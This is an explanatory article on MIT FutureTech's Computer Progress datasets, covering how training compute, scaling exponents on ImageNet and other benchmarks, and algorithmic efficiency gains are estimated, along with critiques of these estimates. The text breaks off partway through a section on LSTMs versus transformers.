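# Computer Progress: MIT's record of how much computing power deep learning needs and how fast algorithms improve

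## What is Computer Progress, and what data does it hold?

Computer Progress is a website that publishes data on how much computing power computer systems have used and how well they performed. Neil Thompson, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), runs it with his group, now called MIT FutureTech. Most of the data concern deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) learns a task from examples. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use deep learning. Training a neural network takes a lot of arithmetic, and the amount has grown quickly since about 2010. Thompson's group wanted to know how much of the field's progress came from that growth and how long the growth could continue.

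The site opened in late 2021. InfoQ, in *MIT Researchers Investigate Deep Learning's Computational Burden* (2021), named four people behind it: Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Keeheon Lee of Yonsei University and Gabriel Manso of the University of Brasilia. By then they had analyzed 1,058 research papers, and they asked other researchers to submit their own results. The site began at a dot-com address and now has one at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The home page there does not mention the old address, so it is unclear whether the group moved the site or kept two versions of it.

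In July 2026 the home page of Computer Progress listed three projects, all dated 2022. The best known is a catalog of deep learning models, which supplied the evidence for Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues' *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. The team posted that paper in July 2020 and revised it in July 2022. The other two projects are Sevilla, Heim and colleagues' *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a history of the computing used to train models since 1952, and *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

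Some tables on Computer Progress have gained data since 2022, while others appear unchanged. On the page for *The Computation Limits of Deep Learning*, the list of English-to-German translation systems still begins with Transformer Cycle (Rev), which Thompson's team already named as the best in the paper's 2022 revision. The page for the project by Sevilla and colleagues lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, language models released in 2023, so someone must have extended that table after the paper came out. Both pages invite visitors to open the database and point out errors.

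### Building the deep learning dataset

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. Researchers count computation in FLOPs, and a model's training compute is the total number used to train it. A benchmark is a fixed test with known right answers that researchers can use to compare models. A model's error rate is the share of the test's items it gets wrong.

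ImageNet, the benchmark with the most data in the catalog, is a collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 classes. The 2010 edition had about 1.26 million training images. To test a model, researchers have it rank the labels for photographs that were not in its training data. They count a top-1 error if the correct label is not ranked first, and a top-5 error if it is not in the first five. The winners of the 2010 ImageNet contest, who did not use deep learning, had a top-5 error rate of 28.2%. Two years later, a team from the University of Toronto won with a neural network called AlexNet, which had a top-5 error rate of 16.4%. Most teams switched to deep learning after that.

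Thompson and colleagues found models by searching for the names of particular tasks and benchmarks on arXiv, an open archive where scientists post papers before peer review. They read the papers by hand and noted each model's score, size, training time and hardware. They then checked the results against a benchmark website where authors upload their papers, code and scores. Few authors state how fast their processors are, so the team mostly took those figures from manufacturers such as NVIDIA and Google, or from public databases including Wikipedia.

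The team used only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, so that error rates would be precise. This excluded generative models of language and audio, including the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Some of the included tasks also fit this rule badly. Translation systems, for example, receive a BLEU score, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Even a good human translator may not get a perfect score, because there are many correct ways to translate a sentence.

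### Two measures of computation

Papers rarely state training compute outright, and the team had to reconstruct it from whatever details the authors gave. One method starts from the model:

network operations = FLOPs per pass × passes per epoch × epochs

A pass is one run of the network on an example, and an epoch is one run through all the training data. Suppose a pass takes 2 billion FLOPs, each epoch includes one pass for each of 1.2 million images, and training lasts 90 epochs. Multiplying these numbers gives a total of about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. If training has several stages, such as general pre-training followed by fine-tuning for one task, the team adds up the FLOPs from each stage.

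The other method starts from the machines:

hardware burden = number of processors × operations per second × seconds of training

In 2017 researchers trained an image model called ResNeXt-101 on eight graphics processors (GPUs) for over ten days. If each processor could perform 10 trillion operations per second (a round number chosen for the example), ten days would give about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. This is the most the hardware could have done in that time. If the processors spent two thirds of the time waiting for data, the network used only a third of that computation. Thompson and colleagues therefore consider hardware burden the less precise measure, but they use it widely because authors report processors and training days more often than operations per pass.

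Both estimates can be wrong because of gaps and inconsistencies in the source papers. Many chips run faster on numbers with fewer digits, and authors generally do not say which precision they used. Some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two, which can double or halve the result. The team converts one-operation counts to two-operation counts where it can tell which method an author used.

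Some developers let a program try out many network designs before they train the final one, and Thompson and colleagues count that search as part of the computing power used for training. Their most extreme example is the Evolved Transformer, a translation system that they put at more than 2 million GPU hours. Critics reply that the search should not count, since it yields a design that needs less computing power to use afterwards. The team accepts that this may be true but points out that somebody still had to run the search. Including it seems right for a record of the computing power it took to reach a result the first time, but would overstate what anyone who later reuses the design needs.

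### What the papers leave out

The 2022 version of the catalog covers 1,527 papers and 785 models on 12 benchmark tasks. Most of the models have a score but no data from which to calculate how much computation they used.

| Benchmark | Papers | Models | With hardware burden | With network operations | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image classification) | 309 | 208 | 36 | 80 | 11 |
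| MS COCO (object detection) | 277 | 116 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text) | 247 | 54 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (question answering) | 147 | 41 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| WMT 2014 (translation, two language pairs) | 223 | 97 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other tasks | 324 | 269 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 785 | 114 | 91 | 11 |

After correcting for 11 models counted twice, 194 of the 785 models, about a quarter, have some kind of compute figure. Half of the ImageNet models have one, compared with only 15% of the rest. CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, has 71 models, none with a compute figure. Because of these gaps, the team dropped the six sparsest tasks from its analysis. Conclusions about "deep learning" from this dataset therefore rely heavily on one image benchmark, ImageNet.

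Thompson and colleagues fitted a line through the 11 models with both measures to convert network operations into hardware burden. The line accounted for 84% of the variation. They applied it to the ImageNet models for which they had only network operations. At most 36 of the 104 data points in their hardware-burden analysis of ImageNet can come directly from reported hardware, and the rest are conversions. They used the same line for object detection, where no model has both measures, so nobody can check whether the conversion holds there.

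Missing figures might also distort the results, depending on which papers omit them. Authors may be more willing to report computation when their model uses little of it for its accuracy. If this tendency is equally strong for small and large models, the data will understate the computation needed at every level of accuracy, but the estimated rate at which computation rises with accuracy will be about right. If the tendency is stronger for one group than the other, the rate will be wrong too. Thompson and colleagues do not compare the models that have compute figures with those that lack them, so the size and direction of any bias are unknown. This matters because the team went on to extrapolate the rate.

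### Training compute since 1952

Sevilla and colleagues studied a simpler question, how fast training compute has grown regardless of the task. They estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Some of their data comes from Computer Progress, with which they say they are collaborating, along with two other trackers, Akronomicon and AI Tracker. The two datasets therefore overlap, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent datasets would be.

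They divide the record into three trends. The growth per year in the table follows from their doubling times.

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | Range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months | 4.3× |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months | 2.3× |

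Until 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers could keep up by buying new computers at the usual price. Growth of more than four times a year is far faster than chips improve, so most of the difference has to come from running more chips for longer. Thompson and colleagues give examples consistent with this. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five to six days in 2012, while Meta Pseudo Labels, an image model from 2020, trained on 2,048 cores of Google's specialized chips for 11 days.

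The large-scale trend begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, when large companies started to train models with far more computation than anyone else. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, a summary of the same research, puts total growth since 2010 at a factor of 10 billion. Doubling every six months for twelve years would give a factor of only about 17 million. The remaining factor of about 600 fits the jump at the start of the large-scale trend, which Sevilla and colleagues put at 100 to 1,000 times in their conclusion, but their abstract gives 10 to 100 times.

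The third trend is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition which systems belonged to it and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. They say that they are not confident in the distinction, and that the slower growth among large models may be noise. Two earlier estimates fitted a single trend to what may have been two, and their results differed widely depending on the sample. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times the computation of AlphaGo Zero from 2017.

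Doubling times measure how quickly developers' use of computing power grew, but not how much performance improved as a result. The deep learning catalog links computing power to performance on benchmarks, and the site's remaining project does the same for older and more practical uses of computers.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Economists usually measure the contribution of computers by what companies spend on them. In MIT News' *Q&A* (2022), Thompson objected that this year's chip may do much more than last year's for the same price. He, Manso and Shuning Ge instead measured the computing power of the systems in five fields and compared it with results.

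They found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with gains of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Elo is a rating scale for players, and a player with a 242-point lead has an expected score of about 80% against the weaker player. The same increase was associated with an improvement of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in three-day temperature forecasts, 6.7 points in protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape), and 43 percentage points in the oil company BP's drilling success rate. Computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance, depending on the field.

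Economic theory typically assumes a power law between inputs and outputs, so that doubling the output always takes the same multiple of the input. The pattern here is harsher:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase. A chess program that is to gain 242 points needs ten times the computing power. For 484 points it needs 100 times, and for 726 points 1,000 times. Steady improvement in the result thus requires exponential growth in the input.

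For decades, that growth came from Moore's law. When computing power doubles every two years, it rises tenfold in about 6.6 years, which adds about 36 Elo points a year in chess. If doubling took four years, the gain would fall to 18 points a year unless somebody bought more machines, and each further tenfold increase would cost ten times as much as the last. In weather forecasting, Thompson's team found that computing power increased a trillionfold over the whole period. That is 12 tenfold increases, each worth a third of a degree of accuracy, or about four degrees in total.

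Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other, and Thompson acknowledged this problem in the interview. His case for causation comes mainly from engineering practice. Weather agencies test whether running a model for twice as long improves the forecast before they buy a computer that can do the longer run in time. When the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration installed a much larger machine all at once, its forecasts improved sharply. This is good evidence that computing power matters in weather forecasting, but weaker evidence for its exact share of the improvement. Thompson said that forecasters also redesigned their programs to make use of each new machine, and the statistical estimate counts the combined gain as an effect of computing.

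The evidence is thinner in the other practical fields. The protein folding estimate rests on five observations, and a straight line can fit five points well by luck. DeepMind's AlphaFold systems also combined a new method with more computation, so their effects are hard to separate. The oil result comes from one company, and its trend can't continue for long. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computation, the success rate would pass 100% within three such increases, wherever it started. The result also understates the benefit of computation, because companies drill the easy wells first and then need better maps just to maintain their success rate.

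Since the study, machine-learned weather models have come to match or beat conventional ones on many measures. They learn patterns from past weather, while the forecasts in Thompson's data came from ever larger simulations of the atmosphere. Increasing computing power tenfold for a third of a degree's improvement is therefore no longer the only way to get a better forecast.

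## How much more computing does a better deep learning model need?

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson's team estimated how much more computation a better model needs, both from theory and from the models in its catalog. In both cases, performance means one divided by the error, so a model that cuts its error from 20% to 10% doubles its performance from 5 to 10. Doubling performance takes at least 2⁴, or 16, times the computation according to the theory, but it took more than 4,000 times as much in the 2022 ImageNet data.

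### The fourth-power argument

The argument starts from a network's parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Image models often have far more parameters than training examples. Noisy Student, the best ImageNet model when the 2020 version came out, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. Classical statistics predicts that such a model will memorize its examples and do badly on new ones. The usual training methods mostly prevent this, and earlier theoretical work had proved that extra parameters can help. From there the team reasons as follows, with n for the number of training examples:

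1. The number of parameters must grow in proportion to n.
2. Training cost is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least as n².
3. Error falls at best as 1/√n. Performance therefore grows at best as √n, and n must grow as performance².
4. Putting these together, computation must grow at least as (performance²)², or performance⁴.

Large language models have fewer parameters than data points. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives a training compute figure for it that implies nearly 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, or about 27 per parameter. Computation still grows with n², because that only requires parameters and data to rise together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025)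 recounts a 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that developers should increase the two in equal proportion as computation grows, so ten times the data still takes 100 times the computation. This is the efficient way to use a computing budget, but developers can instead train a model of fixed size on more data. Computation then grows only in proportion to n, until the model is too small to learn anything more.

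The formula for training compute is better supported. Mertens and colleagues use the standard one for language models, six FLOPs per parameter per token. Some newer networks use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This reduces the computing needed for training, but it changes the exponent only if that fraction shrinks as the network grows.

The 1/√n limit is the weakest step in the argument. In linear regression with d parameters, the root mean squared error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). If d grows as fast as n, as the argument requires, the error does not fall. Thompson's team avoids this problem with regularization, which penalizes a model for using parameters it does not need. With the lasso, one form of regularization, the error shrinks as √(s log d / n), where s is the number of parameters that matter. If s stays fixed, the error shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n. Nobody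 knows whether recognizing objects in photographs depends on a fixed set of factors.

The team used a simulated regression to illustrate how flexibility increases a model's need for data and computation. Only 10 of 1,000 possible parameters mattered. A model with just those 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model with all 1,000 needed 1,500, or 175 when fitted with the lasso. The lasso reduced computation much less than it reduced data. The simulation makes it plausible that flexible models need far more data and computation, but it did not include neural networks.

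Error in the theory also differs from error on a benchmark, where each answer is simply right or wrong. A footnote in the 2020 version relates the error rate to mean squared error, which is the square of the quantity in the theory. Mean squared error can therefore fall as 1/n, and the same steps would then give performance² instead of performance⁴. In 2022 the team argued instead that the 1/√n rate applies to any smooth measure averaged over the data, including the one that developers usually train networks to minimize. A count of wrong answers is not smooth. The team calls the fourth power a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it is not a proven minimum for benchmark scores.

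### The ImageNet regression

To find out how computation had grown in practice, the team fitted a straight line to the logarithms of performance and computation:

log(1/error) = a + b × log(computation)

Without the logarithms, performance is proportional to computationᵇ. Computation is therefore proportional to performance raised to the power 1/b, which is the scaling exponent. Halving the error multiplies the computation needed by 2 to the power 1/b.

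For the 2022 version, the team had data on network operations, an estimate of training compute based on the model, for 80 ImageNet models. The slope b was 0.082 and the exponent was 12.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 14.1. By this estimate, halving the error takes about 4,400 times the computation, with a range of 1,500 to 17,500 times across the confidence interval. The paper's text gives an exponent of 12.5 and a factor of more than 5,000 because the team rounded b to 0.08 before dividing 1 by it. Computation accounted for 71% of the variation in performance. A separate fit to the most efficient tenth of models gave an exponent of 11.9, so inefficient models do not explain the high exponent. Allowing for better algorithms over time raised the exponent to 15.5.

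The 2020 version reported an exponent of 9, which means that halving the error takes about 500 times the computation. The team's 2021 article in *IEEE Spectrum* brought that figure to a wider public. Mind Matters (2021), a news site, quoted the article's example of NASNet-A, a 2018 model that halved AlexNet's error with more than 1,000 times the computing.

The 2020 fit used 51 models and counted only the FLOPs in a single pass through the network, which the team sometimes had to estimate from the number of parameters. The 2022 fit counted the whole training run, including the growth in training data and epochs. The change also corrected a faulty comparison. The 2020 version compared its exponent of 9 for a single pass with a theoretical minimum of 4 for a whole training run. The matching minimum was 2, because in theory the computation for one pass grows only with the number of parameters,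 which grows as performance². The rise in the exponent from 9 to 12 does not show that progress became harder. The 2020 interval, 7 to 13.9, contains the later estimate, and computation accounted for only 43% of the variation.

A bigger uncertainty comes from the direction of the fit. The team predicted performance from computation. Errors in the computation figures flatten the fitted line, and because the exponent is 1/b, a flatter line gives a higher exponent. Predicting computation from performance instead gives exponents of about 8.6 for the 2022 data and 3.9 for the 2020 data, which are the published exponents multiplied by the share of variation each fit accounts for. Halving the error would then take about 390 times the computation on the 2022 data and 15 times on the 2020 data. The reversed fit is biased toward a lower exponent, because factors other than computation also affect performance.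 If both kinds of noise are present, the underlying exponent probably lies between the two estimates, and for 2022 most of that range is below the published interval.

### Results on the other benchmarks

For benchmarks other than ImageNet, the team mostly had to rely on hardware burden, the estimate based on processors and training time. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Benchmark and measure | Models | Exponent | 95% interval | Variation accounted for | Computation to halve the error |
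|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, network operations | 80 | 12.1 | 10.6 to 14.1 | 71% | 4,400× |
| ImageNet, hardware burden | 104 | 10.8 | 9.5 to 12.3 | 70% | 1,800× |
| MS COCO, hardware burden | 20 | 16.0 | 13.0 to 21.3 | 81% | 66,000× |
| SQuAD 1.1, hardware burden | 12 | 10.5 | 8.3 to 14.3 | 87% | 1,400× |
| CoNLL 2003, hardware burden | 12 | 37.2 | 20.4 to 200 | 43% | 160 billion× |

About two thirds of the 104 ImageNet figures for hardware burden were converted from network operations, so the similarity between 10.8 and 12.1 is not much of an independent check.

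The remaining estimates are uncertain. The estimated exponent for MS COCO was around 50 in 2020, based on 33 models, and 16 in 2022, based on 20. The CoNLL interval is too wide to be of much use in estimating computing needs, and the team calls that result preliminary. An August 2020 blog review of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* pointed out that three outliers accounted for almost all of the upward trend in one of the plots for language tasks. The team could not estimate a slope for translation because the models in the 2022 data differed too little in computing power.

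### Power law or exponential

A power law, which the team calls polynomial growth, makes every halving of the error cost the same factor. The team also tested what it calls exponential growth, but it used that name for two different equations. For the ImageNet models with network operations, the error itself falls in a straight line:

error = a − b × log₁₀(computation)

In the 2022 fit, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the error rate by 3.3 percentage points. The fit accounts for 62% of the variation, compared with 71% for the power law. The equation cannot hold for long, since a model with a 20% error rate would reach zero after about six tenfold increases. It predicts faster improvement than the power law when the error rate is close to zero.

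For hardware burden, the 2020 version used an equation that is much more pessimistic:

1/error = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

In this version, performance rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computation, as chess ratings did. Halving error from 20% to 10% adds 5 to performance, and halving it again to 5% adds 10, so the second halving takes twice as many tenfold increases as the first. If the first halving multiplies the computation by 1,000, the second multiplies it by a further million and the third by a further trillion. The team's cost projections use this version.

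In 2020 the pessimistic equation fitted slightly better than the power law on ImageNet (explaining 48% of the variation against 45%) and clearly better on SQuAD (76% against 68%). The power law fitted slightly better on the other three benchmarks. The data cover too small a range to show which equation is right. AlexNet had a top-1 error of roughly 40% and the best model of 2022 had 9%, which is little more than two halvings. The two curves are similar over that range, but a few halvings later the amounts of computing they predict differ by many orders of magnitude.

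### The objection from scaling laws

On 16 July 2020 the writer Gwern criticized *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Gwern complained that Thompson's team had collected scattered results from the literature and ignored a large body of controlled experiments. In those experiments, researchers train one family of models at many sizes and measure how the error falls. The resulting formulas are called scaling laws. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found power laws of this kind for translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). *Machine Learning Scaling*, Gwern's bibliography of the field, lists other examples from 2017 and 2018.

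Gwern was right about the citations. The 2020 reference list omits both the Baidu paper and OpenAI's January 2020 study of scaling in language models, while the 2022 list includes them. A reader of the thread later defended the team by citing the 2022 list, then apologized when Gwern pointed out the dates.

The scientific objection matters more. An experiment can isolate the effect of computing by changing only the size of a model and its training run, whereas published models also differ in design, training data and the skill of their developers. Experiments can also reveal a floor below which the error will not fall. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the error measure used in training followed a power law plus a constant for images, video, mathematics, and combinations of images and text. The MIT regression has no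 such constant. Suppose 5% of ImageNet's test photographs have wrong or ambiguous labels that no model can match. Cutting the total error from 20% to 10% then means cutting the avoidable part from 15% to 5%, a factor of three. If the true exponent were 4, this would take 81 times the computation instead of 16 times, and a regression without a floor would give an exponent above 6.

### The authors' reply

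Thompson's team answered in the 2022 version that experiments on one family of models can only measure what the experimenters chose to build, while published models also reflect new ideas from the rest of the field. Later experiments by Thompson's own group support this. Gundlach and colleagues trained language models of several designs and sizes. A transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) with older components had nearly the same scaling exponent as a modern one, but the LSTM, which transformers replaced, had a clearly worse one. Experiments on LSTMs alone would have missed that improvement.

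The team found that performance rose faster with computing within two well-known families of image models, ResNet and NASNet, than across the field. NASNet had an exponent of 5.3, against about 12 for the field, and a lower exponent means that the same improvement needs less extra computing. This is puzzling, because if the field's results include innovation as well as computing, performance should rise faster across the field than within one family.

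The team's explanation is that researchers often measure such exponents by "scaling down", or making smaller versions of a good large model. If the small versions are unusually bad, the error seems to fall steeply as computation rises, even though the large model is no better than before. In the team's extreme example, a model that becomes useless if it loses a single FLOP of training would appear to scale extremely well. As evidence that this happens in practice, the team extended NASNet's trend to the computation of XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models. The trend predicts an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than any real model had achieved. Since no NASNet had beaten the record so easily, the team concluded that the trend probably does not hold at higher levels of computation.

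The logic is sound, but the evidence is weak. The team did not train a NASNet of that size or cite anyone who had, and researchers may have moved on to other designs. The comparison also counts FLOPs per pass, because the other papers did not report enough to calculate whole training runs, so it misses differences in how long the models trained and on how much data. It also extends a power law without a floor, which is questionable in the MIT regression too. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) gives the team some indirect support. It describes scaling as certain to work, but only with very careful engineering, so a trend among small models does not guarantee the same gains in a large one.

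Experimenters can guard against the problem by tuning each model size separately and using only the best result at each level of computation. Gundlach and colleagues did both, but their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so applying their results to the largest models still requires extrapolation. Noise is another possible explanation for the puzzle. Models from many laboratories scatter more widely than models from one family, and with the team's method, scatter in the computation figures raises the exponent. The reversed fit, at 8.6, closes about half the gap to NASNet.

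### Does the regression measure the effect of computing?

A regression across published models would measure the effect of computing only if models with more of it were otherwise similar. Laboratories with many chips also tend to have more data and newer methods, and the regression counts the benefits of these as effects of computing, which makes the exponent too low. Measurement errors, and small models designed for efficiency, make it too high. Nobody has established which bias is larger. The exponent of 12 is best read as a description of how much more computing the developers of better ImageNet models had used. It does not predict what would happen if a developer gave an existing model ten times the computation, and Gwern is right to prefer experiments for that question.

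Thompson's group has since moved closer to its critics' position. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression includes separate terms for each major developer and for the period of release, which helps separate the effect of computing from the other advantages of a rich laboratory or a later date. It also uses the odds of a correct answer instead of the error. These odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones after a correction for guessing. Computing accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, and almost half was specific to individual models. The data are still observational. Many of the models are variants of the same base model and share one compute figure, and the figures for the largest commercial models are outside estimates.

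In this regression, doubling the odds of a correct answer takes about 7.5 times as much computation, an exponent of 2.9. For major developers' models with above-median computation, it takes about 30 times as much, an exponent of 4.9. These results do not refute the ImageNet estimate, because odds and error rates are different scales, especially when a model gets many answers wrong. But the exponent of 2.9 for all models together is below the theoretical minimum of four, which is further reason to doubt that the minimum applies to benchmark scores.

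## How much computing do better algorithms save?

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same performance with less computation. Thompson's team estimated that three years of this progress on ImageNet was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. Other studies found that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every 8 to 16 months. Newer experiments suggest that developers get much of this saving only if they keep increasing their computing power.

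### Three years for a factor of ten

The estimate comes from the 2022 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. The team took its regression of ImageNet error on network operations and added a term for the year of each model:

log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.065 × log₁₀(computation) − 0.022 × year

Three years of algorithmic improvement lower the logarithm of the error by 3 × 0.022, or 0.066. To get the same reduction from more computation, the logarithm of computation must rise by 0.066 / 0.065, or about 1, which means using about ten times as much computation. One year of algorithmic improvement has the same effect as using about 2.2 times as much computation, so the computation needed for a given error rate halves roughly every 11 months.

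Adding the year also raises the scaling exponent from 12.1 to 15.5, because gains from newer methods are no longer counted as gains from computing. With this exponent, a developer who used only one year's methods would need about 46,000 times the computation to halve the error, instead of 4,400 times. With no extra computation, better methods would take almost 14 years to halve the error. In practice, developers used both. If computation grew by a factor of 4.3 a year, as Sevilla and colleagues found for most models after 2010, the error would halve in just under five years, and better methods would account for about a third of the improvement.

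The calendar year is a crude stand-in for algorithms because it also reflects anything else that improved over time, such as the quality of training data. Errors in the compute figures push the 0.065 estimate toward zero, as in the simpler regression. Dividing by this smaller number makes algorithmic progress look faster than it was.

### Other measurements of deep learning

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI trained AlexNet and a series of newer image models, mostly from public code, and recorded how much computation each needed to match their AlexNet's top-5 error rate of 20.9%. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 model, needed 44 times less than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer epochs, and each epoch took half the computation. Over the seven years between the two models, the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law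 would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period.

The result is sensitive to details of training. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. For every model except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each batch of examples changes the network. The smoothing often made the newer models look two to four times more efficient, with no meaningful change in their final accuracy.

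Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead. Their dataset of 124 ImageNet models extends the one from the 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They estimated separate effects for computation, training data and the year, and found that better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This is close to the MIT team's estimate of 11 months, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because the datasets overlap.

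Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons why they estimated faster progress than OpenAI did. First, OpenAI's target, AlexNet's performance, is easy to reach. An old model can reach it with some extra computation but might need an almost unlimited amount to match a recent model, so a harder target makes progress look faster. In their own calculations, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to about three weeks at 88%. But 60% is close to AlexNet's level, so the choice of target doesn't explain why their estimate is 9 months and OpenAI's is 16. Second, they said the newer software libraries in OpenAI's experiments also helped the old models. This is doubtful too, because faster libraries mostly shorten training time without changing the number of FLOPs. The interval around their estimate, 4 to 25 months, includes OpenAI's figure, so there may be no real difference to explain.

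For language models, the most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, including Thompson. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models and found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues report this as a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. The two figures do not quite match, because halving every eight months for eleven years would give a saving of about 90,000-fold.

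In Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho criticized the 2024 paper's estimate. The paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most computing power also had the best methods, it is hard to separate the effects of computing power and methods statistically. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Even without that correction, the review gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

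| Estimate | Task | Method | Halving time | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* | ImageNet | Regression on published results | 11 months | 2.2× |
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, AlexNet's level | Training old and new models | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet | Regression on published results | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language | Regression on published results | 8 months | 2.8× |

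### Algorithms outside deep learning

Thompson had already studied progress in traditional algorithms, such as those for sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem. They included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which rules out deep learning. For exact algorithms, computer scientists can work out how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n.

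Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it slowed this growth in the worst case. They measured the size of the improvement as

improvement = steps of the old algorithm at size n / steps of the new algorithm at size n

One example in the survey is the maximum subarray problem, the task of finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first solution, from 1977, took on the order of n³ steps, and by 1982 another took on the order of n. That is a millionfold improvement for a list of a thousand numbers and a trillionfold improvement for a list of a million. The survey's overall results also show that the benefit of a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem.

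| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

The hardware figure is the average growth in chip performance from 1978 to 2017, which includes the effects of Moore's law. About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. In some, the known algorithm may already be the best possible. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the number of steps had grown exponentially with problem size and a new algorithm made it grow much more slowly.

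This method ignores constant multipliers, which can make an algorithm that is better in theory useless in practice. To check whether this affected their results, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed fuller step counts for 65% of the algorithm families and found nearly identical improvements. They published the data on a separate website, Algorithm Wiki, where *Improvement Rankings* compares the families' improvement with that of hardware.

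### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues asked whether improvements in language models also depend on scale. They measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is six if the old method needs six times as much computation as the new one to reach the same performance. Researchers had generally assumed that this gain is the same for small and large models. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of computation, and the relevant cases here are those where the gain grows.

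The group first looked for the 22,000-fold saving in small models. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed. The change to the network's design with the largest effect was applying normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, after each layer's main calculation instead of before it. This increased the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. An older way of representing word order increased it by a factor of 1.44, and older learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

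Multiplying these factors together overstates the total gain. When the group reversed four improvements at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much computation, although the separate results multiply to about 3.5. This may be because an old part does more harm in a modern design than in its original one. Including the change from LSTMs to transformers, the total gain at this scale was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token brings it to about 76-fold. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is about 290 times larger than that.

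Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two scale-dependent improvements. The larger is the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM reads a text in order and must carry whatever it needs from earlier words in a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can refer back to earlier words directly. The group trained both designs at many sizes and fitted the same formula to each:

loss = 1.9 + A × computation^(−α)

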